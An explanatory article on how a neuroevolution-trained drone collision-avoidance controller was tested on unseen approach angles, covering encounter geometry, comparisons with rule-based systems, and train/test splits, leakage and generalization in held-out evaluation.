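# Testing a learned drone collision-avoidance controller on encounter angles it was not trained on

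## What is an encounter between two drones, and what must the controller do?

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance in aviation generally as the last of several layers of protection that keep aircraft from hitting one another. Flight planning and altitude rules come first, then air traffic control or a pilot's own lookout. If those fail, an onboard system has roughly a minute to detect the other aircraft and find a way around it. A small drone has much less time. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026; DAA stands for detect and avoid) simulates encounters for an Amazon drone in which the aircraft start less than a kilometer apart and reach their closest point within 20 seconds.

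One way to build such a system is to train a neural network to choose the maneuver. A computer search adjusts the network in simulation until it avoids the other aircraft in a set of practice situations, and the designers then test it on other situations. Behjat, Gabani and Chowdhury (2019) did this at the University at Buffalo in *Training Detection-Range-Frugal Cooperative Collision Avoidance Models for Quadcopters via Neuroevolution*, using 36 angles of approach for training and 180 for testing. The confidence such a test can justify depends partly on the geometry of the encounters.

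### Two drones on converging paths

In an *encounter*, two drones are at the same height, each flying straight at a constant speed, and will reach the point where their tracks cross at nearly the same moment. They will pass dangerously close unless at least one of them maneuvers. The *ownship* is the drone that carries the controller under test, and the *intruder* is the other one. The *controller* is the trained neural network that maps the state of the encounter to an avoidance maneuver; research papers often call it a policy.

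Studies differ in how they model the intruder. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025), which describes a camera-based avoidance system from Carnegie Mellon, assumes an intruder that holds its course and never reacts. In the Buffalo study, both drones carry the same controller and both maneuver.

The *approach angle* is the angle between the two drones' headings. At 90 degrees the tracks cross at right angles, and at 180 degrees the drones meet head-on. The *detection range* is the distance at which a drone can first detect the other aircraft.

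Whether a close pass counts as a collision depends on the *collision threshold*, which varies widely. Behjat and colleagues set it at twice their drone's diameter, or 1.42 m. Callari and colleagues, whose intruders are mostly helicopters and light aircraft, use a cylinder around the drone with a radius and height of 7 m. Crewed aviation uses the "near mid-air collision", which *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) defines as a separation of less than 500 feet (152.4 m) horizontally and less than 100 feet (30.5 m) vertically. That horizontal distance is about a hundred times Behjat and colleagues' 1.42 m, so a collision rate means little without the threshold used to calculate it.

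The *minimum separation* is the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the encounter. The *safety margin* is the minimum separation minus the collision threshold, so a negative margin means a collision. The controller must keep the distance between the aircraft above the threshold throughout the flight.

### The closest point of approach

Before it can avoid anything, the ownship needs a forecast of how close the two aircraft would come if neither maneuvered. Let r be the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and w the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. Relative to the ownship, the intruder moves along the straight line r + wt, and the distance d between them obeys

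d(t)² = |r|² + 2(r·w)t + |w|²t²

where r·w is the dot product (multiply matching components and add). This is a parabola in t that opens upward. Its lowest point lies where the derivative, 2(r·w) + 2|w|²t, equals zero:

T = −(r·w) / |w|²

That is the time of the *closest point of approach*. Putting T back into the first equation gives the miss distance m:

m² = |r|² − (r·w)² / |w|²

Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, derive both results in one step by completing the square, which turns the parabola into d(t)² = |w|²(t − T)² + m². They also stress that a small m alone does not mean a collision is coming. If T is negative, the closest approach is in the past and the aircraft are already separating, so the smallest distance from now on is the current one. If w is zero, the two are flying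 in formation and the distance never changes.

For example, the ownship flies north at 16.67 m/s, and the intruder, 100 m east and 90 m north of it, flies west at the same speed. Then r = (100, 90) and w = (−16.67, −16.67), which gives T = 5.7 seconds. At that time the intruder is 5 m east and 5 m south of the ownship, so the miss distance is 7.1 m. This pass clears the Buffalo threshold by about 5.7 m and the Amazon cylinder by a few centimeters. In crewed aviation it would be well within the threshold for a near mid-air collision.

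The miss-distance formula assumes that both drones fly in straight lines. Once either drone maneuvers, the formula no longer covers the whole flight, so a simulator has to compute the curved paths and find the minimum separation along them.

### Closing speed, and the time it leaves

Suppose both drones fly at speed v and their headings differ by the approach angle A. By the law of cosines,

|w|² = v² + v² − 2v² cos A = 2v²(1 − cos A)

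and since 1 − cos A equals 2 sin²(A/2),

|w| = 2v sin(A/2)

On an exact collision course the relative velocity points straight down the line between the two aircraft, so this is the speed at which the gap shrinks. The Buffalo drones fly at 16.67 m/s, or 60 km/h. For that speed the formula gives:

| Approach angle | Closing speed | Time to close a 50 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 2.9 m/s | 17.2 s |
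| 90 degrees | 23.6 m/s | 2.1 s |
| 180 degrees | 33.3 m/s | 1.5 s |

Flight tests by Kapoor and colleagues provide a check on the method, using the general form of the law of cosines because the drones' speeds sometimes differed. Their ownship flew at 10 m/s. Its closing speed was 20 m/s head-on against a 10 m/s intruder, 11.18 m/s against a 5 m/s intruder crossing at right angles, and 5 m/s when overtaking that slower intruder. All three figures match the calculation. Their cameras can reliably detect the smaller intruder at 287 m, which leaves 14.35 seconds before the drones would meet in the head-on case.

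Head-on encounters leave the least time because sin(A/2) reaches its maximum at 180 degrees. The closing speed at 140 degrees is already 94 percent of the head-on value, though, so the available time changes little between 140 and 180 degrees.

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) gives a simple bound on the range a drone needs. The drone must begin its maneuver before the intruder comes within a critical distance, which is the safety radius plus the closing speed multiplied by the time needed to react and move aside. The paper's quadrotor took 75 milliseconds from first detection to command and about 0.33 seconds to move out of the way. With those times and a safety radius of 0.8 m, the closing speeds in the table give critical distances of about 2 m at 10 degrees, 10 m at 90 and 14 m at 180. These distances are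 minimums, because they leave no margin for a late detection or a poor estimate of the intruder's velocity.

The approach angle also changes which maneuver works. When two drones of equal speed are on a collision course, the intruder sits at 90 − A/2 degrees off the ownship's nose, where A is the approach angle. That puts it almost directly to the side at 10 degrees and dead ahead at 180. To avoid the intruder, the ownship has to shift across the line along which the intruder is approaching. Braking shifts the ownship backward along its own track, so nearly all of the shift is useful at 10 degrees and none of it is at 180. The opposite is true of a sideways shift. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) reports that slowing down in a head-on encounter delays the collision but cannot prevent it. Its speed-only system also did badly when one aircraft overtook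 another, which cannot happen between drones of equal speed.

The controller must choose what kind of maneuver to make and how large to make it. The better kind changes somewhere between shallow and head-on encounter angles.

### Rules, tables and learned controllers

The oldest automatic approach is a geometric rule. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects both aircraft's paths straight ahead and reacts when the time to closest approach and the miss distance fall below set limits. As Katz and colleagues describe it, TCAS then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after a five-second delay for the pilot, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. The method in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016)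 applies similar reasoning to drones. It computes the closest approach for each candidate heading and chooses the safe heading nearest to the drone's goal.

An engineer can work out on paper how a geometric rule will respond to any encounter, but it is harder to tell whether the response is a good one, so even a transparent rule needs testing under the conditions in which it will be used. Callari and colleagues compared two rules on the same 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 of which ended in a collision if the drone did nothing. Steering directly away from the intruder's predicted position reduced the number of collisions to 81. Steering away from the plane that contains both flight directions, which makes the choice of direction less sensitive to errors in the estimated distance, reduced it to 34. When the researchers halved the vertical room for the maneuver, however, the first rule performed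 better.

A second approach is to do most of the computation in advance and store the results in a table. ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, divides the possible encounters into a grid and stores a score for every maneuver at every grid point. Dynamic programming computes the scores by working backward from the moment of collision, using probabilities for how the intruder might accelerate and how fast the pilot will respond. In flight, the system looks up the current state and selects the maneuver with the best score.

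The problem is the table's size. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the horizontal table for unmanned aircraft, which has seven variables, five possible advisories and 120 million grid points. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. Julian et al. trained a neural network to imitate the table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

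A network of that sort can be checked at every grid point, because the table holds the right output for each one. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run their networks on every grid point of two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X and store a correction wherever a network is wrong. Their best designs get at least 97 percent of the points right unaided, and a small table corrects the rest.

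The learned controllers discussed here take in the state of an encounter and output a maneuver. There is no correct maneuver to compare it with, so it can be judged only by what happens next in the simulation. The Buffalo controller takes the positions and velocities of both drones and chooses whether to change speed or direction, and by how much. The controller in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) outputs probabilities for slowing down, holding speed or accelerating. Its training penalized losses of separation and rewarded efficient flight, and whatever it learned about safety is stored in its numerical parameters, with no explicit rules to inspect.

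This avoids storing a grid, and the designers need not know the right maneuver beforehand. But nobody can tell what such a controller will do at an approach angle of 137 degrees without running it. Katz and colleagues warn that solutions from deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, are often brittle and need careful tuning. Christensen and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can certify correct behavior across a large space of inputs.

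### Why training uses few encounters and testing uses others

The search for a good controller tests each candidate network by simulating every training encounter and scoring the results. Testing 3,000 candidates takes 108,000 simulated encounters if the training set has 36 of them, and 540,000 if it has 180. The reason to keep the training set small is to limit this computation. But a good training score is weak evidence that a controller will work at other angles, because the search keeps whichever network did best on the training encounters, even if it did so by luck. Evidence about other angles has to come from *held-out encounters*, which the designers use for testing and never for training or choosing the controller. This practice is established in reinforcement learning, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its version "train-on-few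 then test-on-unseen". The gap between training and held-out scores can be large. In *Latent learning* (2025), agents that learned to move around simple grid worlds from 100 maps instead of 3,072 did much worse on the tests of generalization.

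## How was a controller trained on 36 approach angles and tested on 180?

Behjat and colleagues published their study in May 2019. The experiment is small by 2026 standards and mostly involves plane geometry. The drones, their speeds and their altitude are the same in every encounter, and only the approach angle changes.

### One network on both drones

The two quadcopters are identical and carry copies of the same network, which picks either a speed change of up to 5 m/s or a direction change of up to 30 degrees. Training makes the two drones' moves fit together beforehand, so they do not coordinate in flight, which would add computation and risk. Behjat and colleagues call these pairs of moves reciprocal actions.

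*Adaptive Neuroevolution with Genetic Operator Control and Two-way Complexity Variation* (Behjat, Maurer and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, describes the network's inputs and outputs more fully. The four inputs are the separation of the two drones along two axes and the other drone's velocity along the same axes. The three outputs are the size of the speed change, the size of the turn, and a number that selects between changing speed and turning. If that number is 0.5 or less, one drone accelerates and the other slows down. Otherwise both turn left. Afterwards they return to their original paths and speeds.

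The drones must both turn left or both turn right. Suppose one flies north and the other south, and they meet head-on. If the northbound drone turned left and the southbound drone turned right, both would veer west and still collide. If both turn left, the northbound drone veers west and the southbound drone veers east.

This works at other approach angles too. Let w again be the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. If both drones turn left by an angle φ, both velocities rotate by φ, so the difference between them also rotates by φ and keeps its length. Before the turn, w pointed straight along the line between the drones. If they are a distance D apart when they turn, they will now miss each other by

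m = D sin φ

This formula does not include the approach angle. Whatever the angle between the drones' headings, a full 30-degree turn makes the miss distance half the gap between them when they turned.

For a speed change the approach angle matters a great deal. If one drone speeds up by δ and the other slows by δ, the change adds a vector of length 2δ cos(A/2) at right angles to w, which itself has length 2v sin(A/2). The relative velocity therefore rotates by an angle θ given by

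tan θ = (δ/v) / tan(A/2)

and the miss distance is D sin θ. With v = 16.67 m/s and the full change of 5 m/s, δ/v is 0.3:

| Approach angle | Rotation from a full turn | Rotation from a full speed change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30 degrees | 74 degrees |
| 55 degrees | 30 degrees | 30 degrees |
| 90 degrees | 30 degrees | 17 degrees |
| 140 degrees | 30 degrees | 6 degrees |
| 180 degrees | 30 degrees | 0 degrees |

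The speed change is the stronger maneuver below about 55 degrees, and the turn is stronger above that. This estimate assumes that drones turn and accelerate instantly, which real quadcopters do not, so the actual crossover will differ somewhat.

Two copies of one network can make one drone brake and the other accelerate because different position inputs are enough to give the drones opposite roles. When two drones of equal speed are on a collision course, the first has the second on its left, and the second has the first on its right. The exception is an exactly head-on encounter, where changing speed wouldn't help anyway.

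### Training for the shortest detection range

Behjat and colleagues trained their controller to need as little warning as possible. A controller that can wait until the other drone is close can work with less capable sensors. A designer could instead train a controller to make small detours, save energy or keep the drones as far apart as possible.

For a given network and approach angle, a shorter detection range generally means a later maneuver and a closer pass. The required detection range is the one at which the minimum separation equals the collision threshold of 1.42 m. No formula gives this range for a simulated flight, so a root search finds it by repeatedly simulating the encounter and adjusting the range based on whether the drones come too close.

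The idealized geometry shows how such a search proceeds. In a head-on encounter where both drones make a full left turn 0.1 seconds after detection, the reaction time in the 2022 paper, they close 3.3 m before turning. With a detection range of 8 m, they are 4.7 m apart when they turn and miss by 2.3 m. With 6 m, they are 2.7 m apart and miss by only 1.3 m, which counts as a collision. The search then halves the interval between the two ranges. The drones pass safely at 7 m and again at 6.5 m, and after a few more halvings the search settles near 6.2 m.

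Training repeated the search at 36 approach angles, from 5 to 180 degrees in steps of 5. Each candidate network's score was the largest of its 36 required ranges, and the aim was to make it as small as possible.

Scoring by the worst case is attractive for a safety system because an average can hide a failure at one angle. A network that needs 4 m of warning at 35 angles and 12 m at the remaining one averages 4.2 m, but a drone with a 5 m sensor would collide at that angle. The worst-case objective scores this network at 12 m, so the search can improve the score only by reducing the warning needed at that angle.

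The drawback is that training does not reward the network for doing better at the easier angles. In the idealized geometry, the head-on encounter requires 6.2 m even with the best maneuver. At 90 degrees the drones close more slowly, and any turn of more than about 22 degrees requires less than 6.2 m. At 10 degrees, a turn of 14 degrees is enough. A network that turns by 22 degrees at a right-angle crossing gets the same score as one that turns by 30, although it passes closer to the other drone. Training therefore leaves much of the controller's behavior undetermined, except near head-on.

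The root search finds a detection range at which the network avoids a collision, but this does not by itself show that every longer range is safe. The separation at detection is one of the network's inputs, so changing the detection range can change the maneuver. A network might turn when it detects the other drone at 6.2 m but change speed when it detects it at 7 m, and changing speed could be the worse choice. A real sensor will sometimes detect the other drone at a longer range than the one the search found.

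### How neuroevolution builds the network

Neuroevolution trains neural networks by a process modeled on natural selection. It scores a population of random networks, breeds new ones from the better performers and repeats. In some versions, the designer chooses the wiring and only the weights evolve, which are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The Buffalo group's algorithm, AGENT (Adaptive Genomic Evolution of Neural Network Topologies), builds on an older algorithm called NEAT and evolves the weights and wiring together.

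The 2019 study used a population of 100 networks and ran the search for 30 generations. Behjat, Maurer and colleagues give the fullest account of what happens in each generation. AGENT first sorts the networks into species, which are groups with similar wiring. This keeps the search from discarding a network too soon after it gains a node, when it usually performs badly until its weights adjust.

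Each tournament draws a random set of networks and puts the fittest few into the mating pool, which supplies the parents. A child inherits the connections its parents share, taking each weight from one parent or the other at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

Mutation then alters the children. It can change a weight by a small random amount, add or delete a connection, insert a node into an existing connection, or remove a node. Deletions happen at 80 percent of the rate of additions, so networks have a slight tendency to grow. Mutation can also change how a node responds to its inputs, including whether it reacts to their current value or to how fast they are changing.

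In such searches, the population often becomes too uniform and stops improving. AGENT therefore measures how much the networks' wiring differs across the population. When this diversity drops below a planned level, which declines gradually over the run, the algorithm relaxes the tournaments so that weaker networks have a better chance of breeding. It also lowers the mutation rate when the average network falls behind the best one, since too much mutation makes the search nearly random.

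The whole run took about 3.5 hours on a workstation, or roughly 0.12 seconds for each of its 108,000 root searches.

Supervised learning, the more conventional choice, would have trained the network to reproduce known right answers. Finding the right maneuver for each encounter requires a separate optimization, and Behjat and colleagues calculated that the same amount of computing would have produced only 90 labeled examples. Each example would have taken as much computing as about 1,200 of the evolutionary run's root searches.

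A supervised network would also, in a sense, have been trained on the wrong quantity. Its training minimizes the difference between its output and the stored answer, but a small error in the maneuver can still reduce the passing distance from 1.5 m to 1.4 m. Neuroevolution optimizes the required detection range directly. It also copes with the switch between speed and direction, where the maneuver changes abruptly as one output crosses 0.5. Gradient-based training adjusts weights by following slopes, and such a jump has no useful slope.

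These results don't show that neuroevolution is the better method in general. Behjat, Maurer and colleagues also compared AGENT with published reinforcement learning results on standard control problems. On a simulated lunar landing, AGENT averaged 87 points, against about 200 for the published method. On a two-legged walking task it scored 4.5, against about 250, which they attributed to the larger number of variables. AGENT beat the published results on two simpler problems. The drone task, with four inputs and three outputs, is small enough to suit AGENT, but adaptive HyperNEAT, another well-known evolutionary algorithm, had found no workable network for the 2022 version after 100 generations.

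Evolution is also random, so repeated runs can produce quite different results. On one of the standard problems, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, five AGENT runs had an average score of −84 with a standard deviation of 24. Testing the finished drone controller covers only one network, from a single run.

### The test at every whole degree

Behjat and colleagues tested the trained network in simulation at every whole-degree approach angle from 1 to 180. It avoided a collision every time. The minimum separation tended to fall as the approach angle neared head-on, with rises and dips along the way.

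The overall fall is expected from the geometry. If the drones always detect each other at the same range, they lose more of the gap during the reaction delay when they close faster. With a range of 8 m, a 0.1-second delay and a full turn, the idealized miss distance is 3.9 m at 10 degrees, 2.8 m at 90 and 2.3 m at 180. That decline is smooth, so the unevenness must have another source. One possible source is the network's maneuvers, which the training objective constrains only loosely at the easier angles.

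Only 144 of the 180 test angles were new to the network and so test generalization. The other 36 are the training angles, where success is close to automatic because the training score is by definition a detection range long enough for every one of them. The controller succeeded at all 144 new angles.

How impressive that is depends on how hard it is to match without learning. In the idealized geometry, a rule that always turns both drones left by 30 degrees, whatever the approach angle, would also pass at every angle, provided that the drones hold the turn until they are past each other. It would also match the best possible training score, because the head-on encounter sets that score and a full left turn is the best maneuver there. A network could therefore do very well in this test by learning little more than to turn hard left.

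The uneven separation suggests that the trained network's behavior was less simple than the fixed rule. Running that rule in the same simulator is still the natural baseline, and would show how much of the success at the 144 new angles comes from training and how much from a well-chosen pair of maneuvers.

### The follow-up with a slower drone

The group developed the idea of reciprocal actions further in a framework called TRACE (training reciprocal actions for collision evasion). The 2022 paper cites *Learning reciprocal actions for cooperative collision avoidance in quadrotor unmanned aerial vehicles* (Behjat, Paul and Chowdhury, 2019) as the source of TRACE. Behjat, Maurer and colleagues then trained a new network for a different quadcopter that flies at 8 m/s, keeping the worst-case objective and again varying only the approach angle.

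The best networks in the random starting population needed at most 5.2 m of warning to avoid every training collision, which fits the suspicion that these collisions are easy to avoid. The search converged in about 15 generations, and the final network needed at most 3.5 m. It had only 5 hidden nodes and 26 connections.

This time the researchers tested the controller only on the 144 angles it had not been trained on. They computed the required detection range at each angle instead of recording how close the drones came. This range varied smoothly with angle and always stayed below the worst-case 3.5 m. It is more informative than a count of collisions because it shows how much warning the controller needs at each angle and can be compared directly with a sensor's range.

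The paper's table of settings lists the drone's diameter as 92 cm, which is almost certainly a misprint for 92 mm. The same table lists the drone's weight as 28 g, and a drone 92 cm wide would have a collision threshold of 1.84 m. Two such drones meeting head-on at 8 m/s each, with 3.5 m of warning, would be 1.9 m apart after the 0.1-second reaction time, and each would have to turn instantly by about 76 degrees to stay outside that threshold. A diameter of 92 mm, with a threshold of 18 cm, fits both the weight and the result.

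With 3.5 m of warning, the two drones have 0.22 seconds before they would meet head-on, and the reaction time takes almost half of that. The network met its objective, which was to need as little warning as possible. An operator who wanted a comfortable margin would fit a sensor with a longer range.

The second study makes it less likely that the first result was luck with a single network. A newly trained network, for a drone flying at half the speed, also worked on 144 angles that were not in its training set. But the study tested the same group's method on the same kind of encounter, and the fixed left turn would be a strong baseline here too.

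### An earlier test with five variables

In March 2019, two months before the 36-angle study, the same group reported testing a network on encounters that varied in five variables describing the drones' positions and orientations. The network avoided a collision in all 50 training encounters but failed to avoid one in 8 of 200 unseen encounters.

For comparison, the researchers also ran an optimizer that searched for a good maneuver separately for each of the 200 encounters, so it did not have to generalize from one to another. It succeeded in 196. In the other four, there may have been no permitted maneuver that would have worked, or the optimizer may have missed one. The network failed in at least four of the encounters that the optimizer resolved, so a safe maneuver existed in those cases.

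Both networks had perfect records on their training encounters, yet one had eight collisions on unseen encounters and the other had none.

The most natural explanation is that the training encounters were packed more closely together in the later study. Its 36 angles varied only one thing and were 5 degrees apart, and a controller that works at 85 and 90 degrees will probably work at 87. The earlier training set spread 50 encounters over five variables. Covering every combination of two values per variable takes 32 encounters, and three values per variable takes 243, so 50 encounters were enough for only a high and a low value of each. Using 36 values per variable, as the later study did for angle, would take 36 to the fifth power, or about 60 million encounters. An unseen encounter in the March test could therefore easily differ from every training encounter in several variables at once.

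The five-variable encounters may also be harder for the controller. When two drones of equal speed are on an exact collision course, one fixed maneuver works in many encounters. When their relative positions also vary, the drones may already be on course to pass slightly to one side of each other, and a turn that widens the gap in one encounter closes it in another. A left turn that works at every approach angle in the May study could then cause a collision that would not have happened otherwise. The network has to distinguish these cases, and 50 examples may be too few for it to learn how.

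The comparison cannot show why the result improved from 192 out of 200 to 144 out of 144, because the two studies also differ in what the training optimized and in the maneuvers the network could choose. Some of the improvement may be due to the worst-case objective, or to maneuvers that are easier to use safely. A cleaner experiment would keep the May study's objective and maneuvers, let the encounters vary in one more variable at a time, and record when the first held-out collisions appear. If they appeared as soon as the drones' starting positions varied, the 144 successes would be due more to the narrow test than to the controller.

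## How different are the held-out encounters from the training encounters?

All 144 held-out angles in the Buffalo test are close to a training angle. The training angles are 5 degrees apart, and 140 of the held-out angles lie between two of them. Half of those 140 are 1 degree from the nearest training angle, and the other half are 2 degrees away. The remaining four held-out angles (1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees) are below the lowest training angle.

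Closing speed is more sensitive to changes in angle when the angle is small. Moving from 180 to 178 degrees changes it by less than 0.02 percent, while moving from 5 to 7 degrees raises it by 40 percent. At 1 degree the drones close at only 0.3 m/s, a fifth of the speed at 5 degrees, and take 27 seconds to close an 8 m gap. The only test angles outside the training range were therefore the ones where the drones have the most time to avoid a collision.

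### Interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews how researchers test learned controllers in situations that training did not include. It distinguishes three kinds of test. For example, suppose a designer trains a drone controller at every approach angle with both drones flying at 16 m/s, and at every speed from 8 to 16 m/s in right-angle crossings.

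*Interpolation* means testing inside the region that the training encounters fill, for example at 87.5 degrees and 16 m/s when training used whole degrees. *Combinatorial interpolation* means testing values that each appeared in training but never together, such as 140 degrees at 8 m/s. *Extrapolation* means testing a value outside the training range, such as 20 m/s. It gets harder as more variables fall outside their training ranges.

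Kirk and colleagues formally limit combinatorial interpolation to the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Their own example is looser. Training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. They count friction and gravity both at 0.5 as combinatorial interpolation, although that point lies outside the hull. The drone encounter at 140 degrees and 8 m/s fits this looser reading because each value is familiar from training separately.

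New combinations of speed and angle can be hard even when each value appears in training. In the idealized geometry, a full speed change of 5 m/s rotates the relative velocity of two 8 m/s drones by 32 degrees in a right-angle crossing, slightly more than the 30 degrees from a full turn. The controller could reasonably learn from this that slow drones should change speed. At an encounter angle of 140 degrees, the same speed change rotates the relative velocity by only 13 degrees, and turning is much better. Nothing in the training set shows whether to turn or change speed when the drones are both slow and nearly head-on.

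The Buffalo test varies only the approach angle, so it is almost entirely interpolation and contains no new combinations. Behjat and colleagues acknowledge that identical drones at one height are "a sort of niche domain" and propose different drones and altitude changes as future work.

Changing the approach angle also changes only the starting state of the encounter, while a heavier drone or an intruder that behaves differently would change how the encounter unfolds after that (its dynamics). Tests that vary the starting state are more common in general. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 76 percent vary the starting state and 35 percent vary the dynamics. The Amazon simulations by Callari and colleagues vary more than the approach angle. Their intruders fly a range of geometries and closing speeds and include helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ultralights and hot-air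 balloons.

### Harder ways to divide the encounters

A designer can make a held-out test harder without adding any encounters, by choosing which ones to leave out of training.

| Training encounters | Held-out encounters | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 degrees | The whole degrees between them | Interpolation, at most 2 degrees from training |
| 5 to 35 and 75 to 180 degrees | 36 to 74 degrees | Interpolation, up to 20 degrees from training |
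| 5 to 135 degrees | 140 to 180 degrees | Extrapolation, up to 45 degrees from training |
| All angles at 10 to 15 m/s | All angles at 20 m/s | Extrapolation in speed |
| All angles and speeds, except slow drones near head-on | Slow drones near head-on | Combinatorial interpolation |

The training encounters leave out angles from 36 to 74 degrees. For the Buffalo drones, the better maneuver switches from changing speed to turning at about 55 degrees, which is inside that gap. The controller would have to make this switch somewhere in the gap without having trained on any encounters there.

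Leaving out 140 to 180 degrees would expose a different problem, which is that the detection range calculated from the training encounters can be too short even if the controller generalizes perfectly. Suppose the controller learns to make a full left turn at every large angle, which is the right maneuver. In the idealized geometry, it needs 5.9 m of warning at 135 degrees, so judging by its training score, a sensor with that range would be enough. In a head-on encounter, the same turn with 5.9 m of warning gives a miss distance of 1.3 m, which is a collision.

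Speed also changes the problem, because a 5 m/s adjustment matters less to a faster drone. The angle at which turning becomes the stronger maneuver falls from 82 degrees at 10 m/s to 60 at 15 m/s and 47 at 20 m/s. A controller trained on the two lower speeds would have to extrapolate that trend to 20 m/s. The Buffalo group did not test this kind of extrapolation in its follow-up study, because it trained a new network for its 8 m/s drone instead of trying the old one at that speed.

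The most relevant split depends on how the operator will use the drone. If a fleet always flies at one speed, failing the speed test does not matter. If the fleet will meet other operators' drones, a split that holds out a type of intruder is more relevant than any split by angle.

### When a held-out encounter is not really new

*Leakage* is anything that lets information about the test encounters into training. The simplest form is a duplicate. Because the two Buffalo drones are interchangeable, an encounter at 220 degrees, measured clockwise, is the 140-degree encounter seen from the other drone. Behjat and colleagues stop at 180 degrees, which avoids the problem. If a designer instead trained on a random half of the whole-degree angles from 1 to 359, about half of the test encounters would have a duplicate in training.

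If the drones fly at different speeds, the two encounters become mirror images. They are no longer the same, since a drone that always turns left turns toward the intruder in one and away from it in the other. But they are closely related, and designers often enlarge a training set by adding mirrored copies. If they do, they should keep mirrored copies of test encounters out of training too. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) describes a similar case in self-driving car data, which included the same places driven in different directions, so that different images showed effectively the same scenes.

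A random split can also separate moments of a single flight. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated two-drone scenarios. The researchers shuffled 10 million samples, held out a quarter of them, and took the nearly identical errors on the training and held-out samples as evidence that the network generalized. Shuffling individual samples normally puts neighboring moments of the same scenario on both sides of the split, so the errors would agree closely even if the network did badly in new scenarios. Putting all samples from a scenario on the same side avoids this problem.

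Such mistakes are common in machine learning. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines 128 widely used sets of time-series data and finds that in 41 the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of those, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series. This kind of leakage can raise test scores substantially. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage, and had no measurable effect on the two with little or none. Those figures come from image classification, so they don't show how much leakage would affect results for a drone.

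Leakage can happen even when the training and test sets do not overlap, if the designers use the test results to choose the controller. Suppose a team trains ten networks, each of which collides in 2 percent of encounters, and tests each one on 144 encounters drawn at random. A single network has about a 5 percent chance of having no collisions in its test, since 0.98 to the power of 144 is 0.055. If the networks fail in different encounters, the chance that at least one of the ten finishes without a collision is about 43 percent. The team might pick that network and report no collisions, but its true collision rate is still 2 percent. The usual remedy is to use one set for training, another for choosing among controllers, and a third only once, at the end.

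### How much the distance from training matters

Two tests on held-out scenes can give very different results. In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) trained quadrotor controllers to fly through clutter using a single forward-facing depth camera. They compared an existing baseline with a version that added only a training penalty for flying fast near obstacles. They also trained a full version, called ClearNav, with two more changes to the training objective and a wider range of speeds.

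| Test | Baseline success | Modified controller's success |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenes from the first training stage's family | About 99% | About 99% (speed penalty only) |
| Four unfamiliar scenarios, same commanded speeds | 90.6% | 97.2% (speed penalty only) |
| All 18 unfamiliar scenarios with fixed obstacles | 90.3% | 97.1% (full ClearNav) |
| Eleven scenarios with moving obstacles | 64.0% | 73.9% (full ClearNav) |

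The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they involve the same two controllers. The speed penalty made no measurable difference on held-out scenes like those of the first training stage, so that test alone would have given no reason to prefer the controller with the penalty. On unfamiliar scenarios, the penalty cut the collision rate from 8.4 to 2.6 percent.

The tie is less surprising than it looks because the first training stage took place in an empty walled arena, where a controller has little to hit, and each check used only 80 flights. The 18-scenario suite was much more varied, with 5 to 80 obstacles, arenas 10 to 25 m across, and commanded speeds of 0.5 to 10 m/s. Each controller made 2,304 flights. Both succeeded every time with five obstacles, and the difference appeared as the scenes became more crowded.

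Whether a test is extrapolation also depends on the speeds each controller was trained on. The baseline's first stage used speeds from 1 to 5 m/s, so the scenarios at 7 to 10 m/s were outside its range. ClearNav's first stage used 0.5 to 10 m/s, which includes every speed in the suite. Its advantage across all 18 scenarios may therefore come partly from broader training. The four-scenario comparison addresses this by commanding both controllers to fly at 2 to 4 m/s, which both first stages covered.

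Moving obstacles were new to both controllers, and both did much worse. The gap between them could be chance (p = 0.084), since each flew only 24 times per scenario. In a separate series with traffic crossing the drone's path, the baseline's success rate fell from 83 percent with obstacles moving at 1 m/s to 38 percent at 5 m/s, and the rate for the version with only the speed penalty fell from 96 to 33 percent. This is the most relevant result for collision avoidance between aircraft, because the other aircraft is always moving.

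Learned controllers sometimes extrapolate well. *RAPTOR* (2025) reports that a controller for stabilizing and steering quadrotors also flew one with four different propellers, although no drone in its training had mixed propellers. In *Dreaming Falcon* (2025), by contrast, two learned models of a quadcopter's motion predicted familiar flights accurately but failed when the drone went from hovering to forward flight. The researchers suspect that the models had learned each flight condition separately and missed the transition. A good interpolation score doesn't show whether a new controller will also extrapolate well.

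### Learning from very few training conditions

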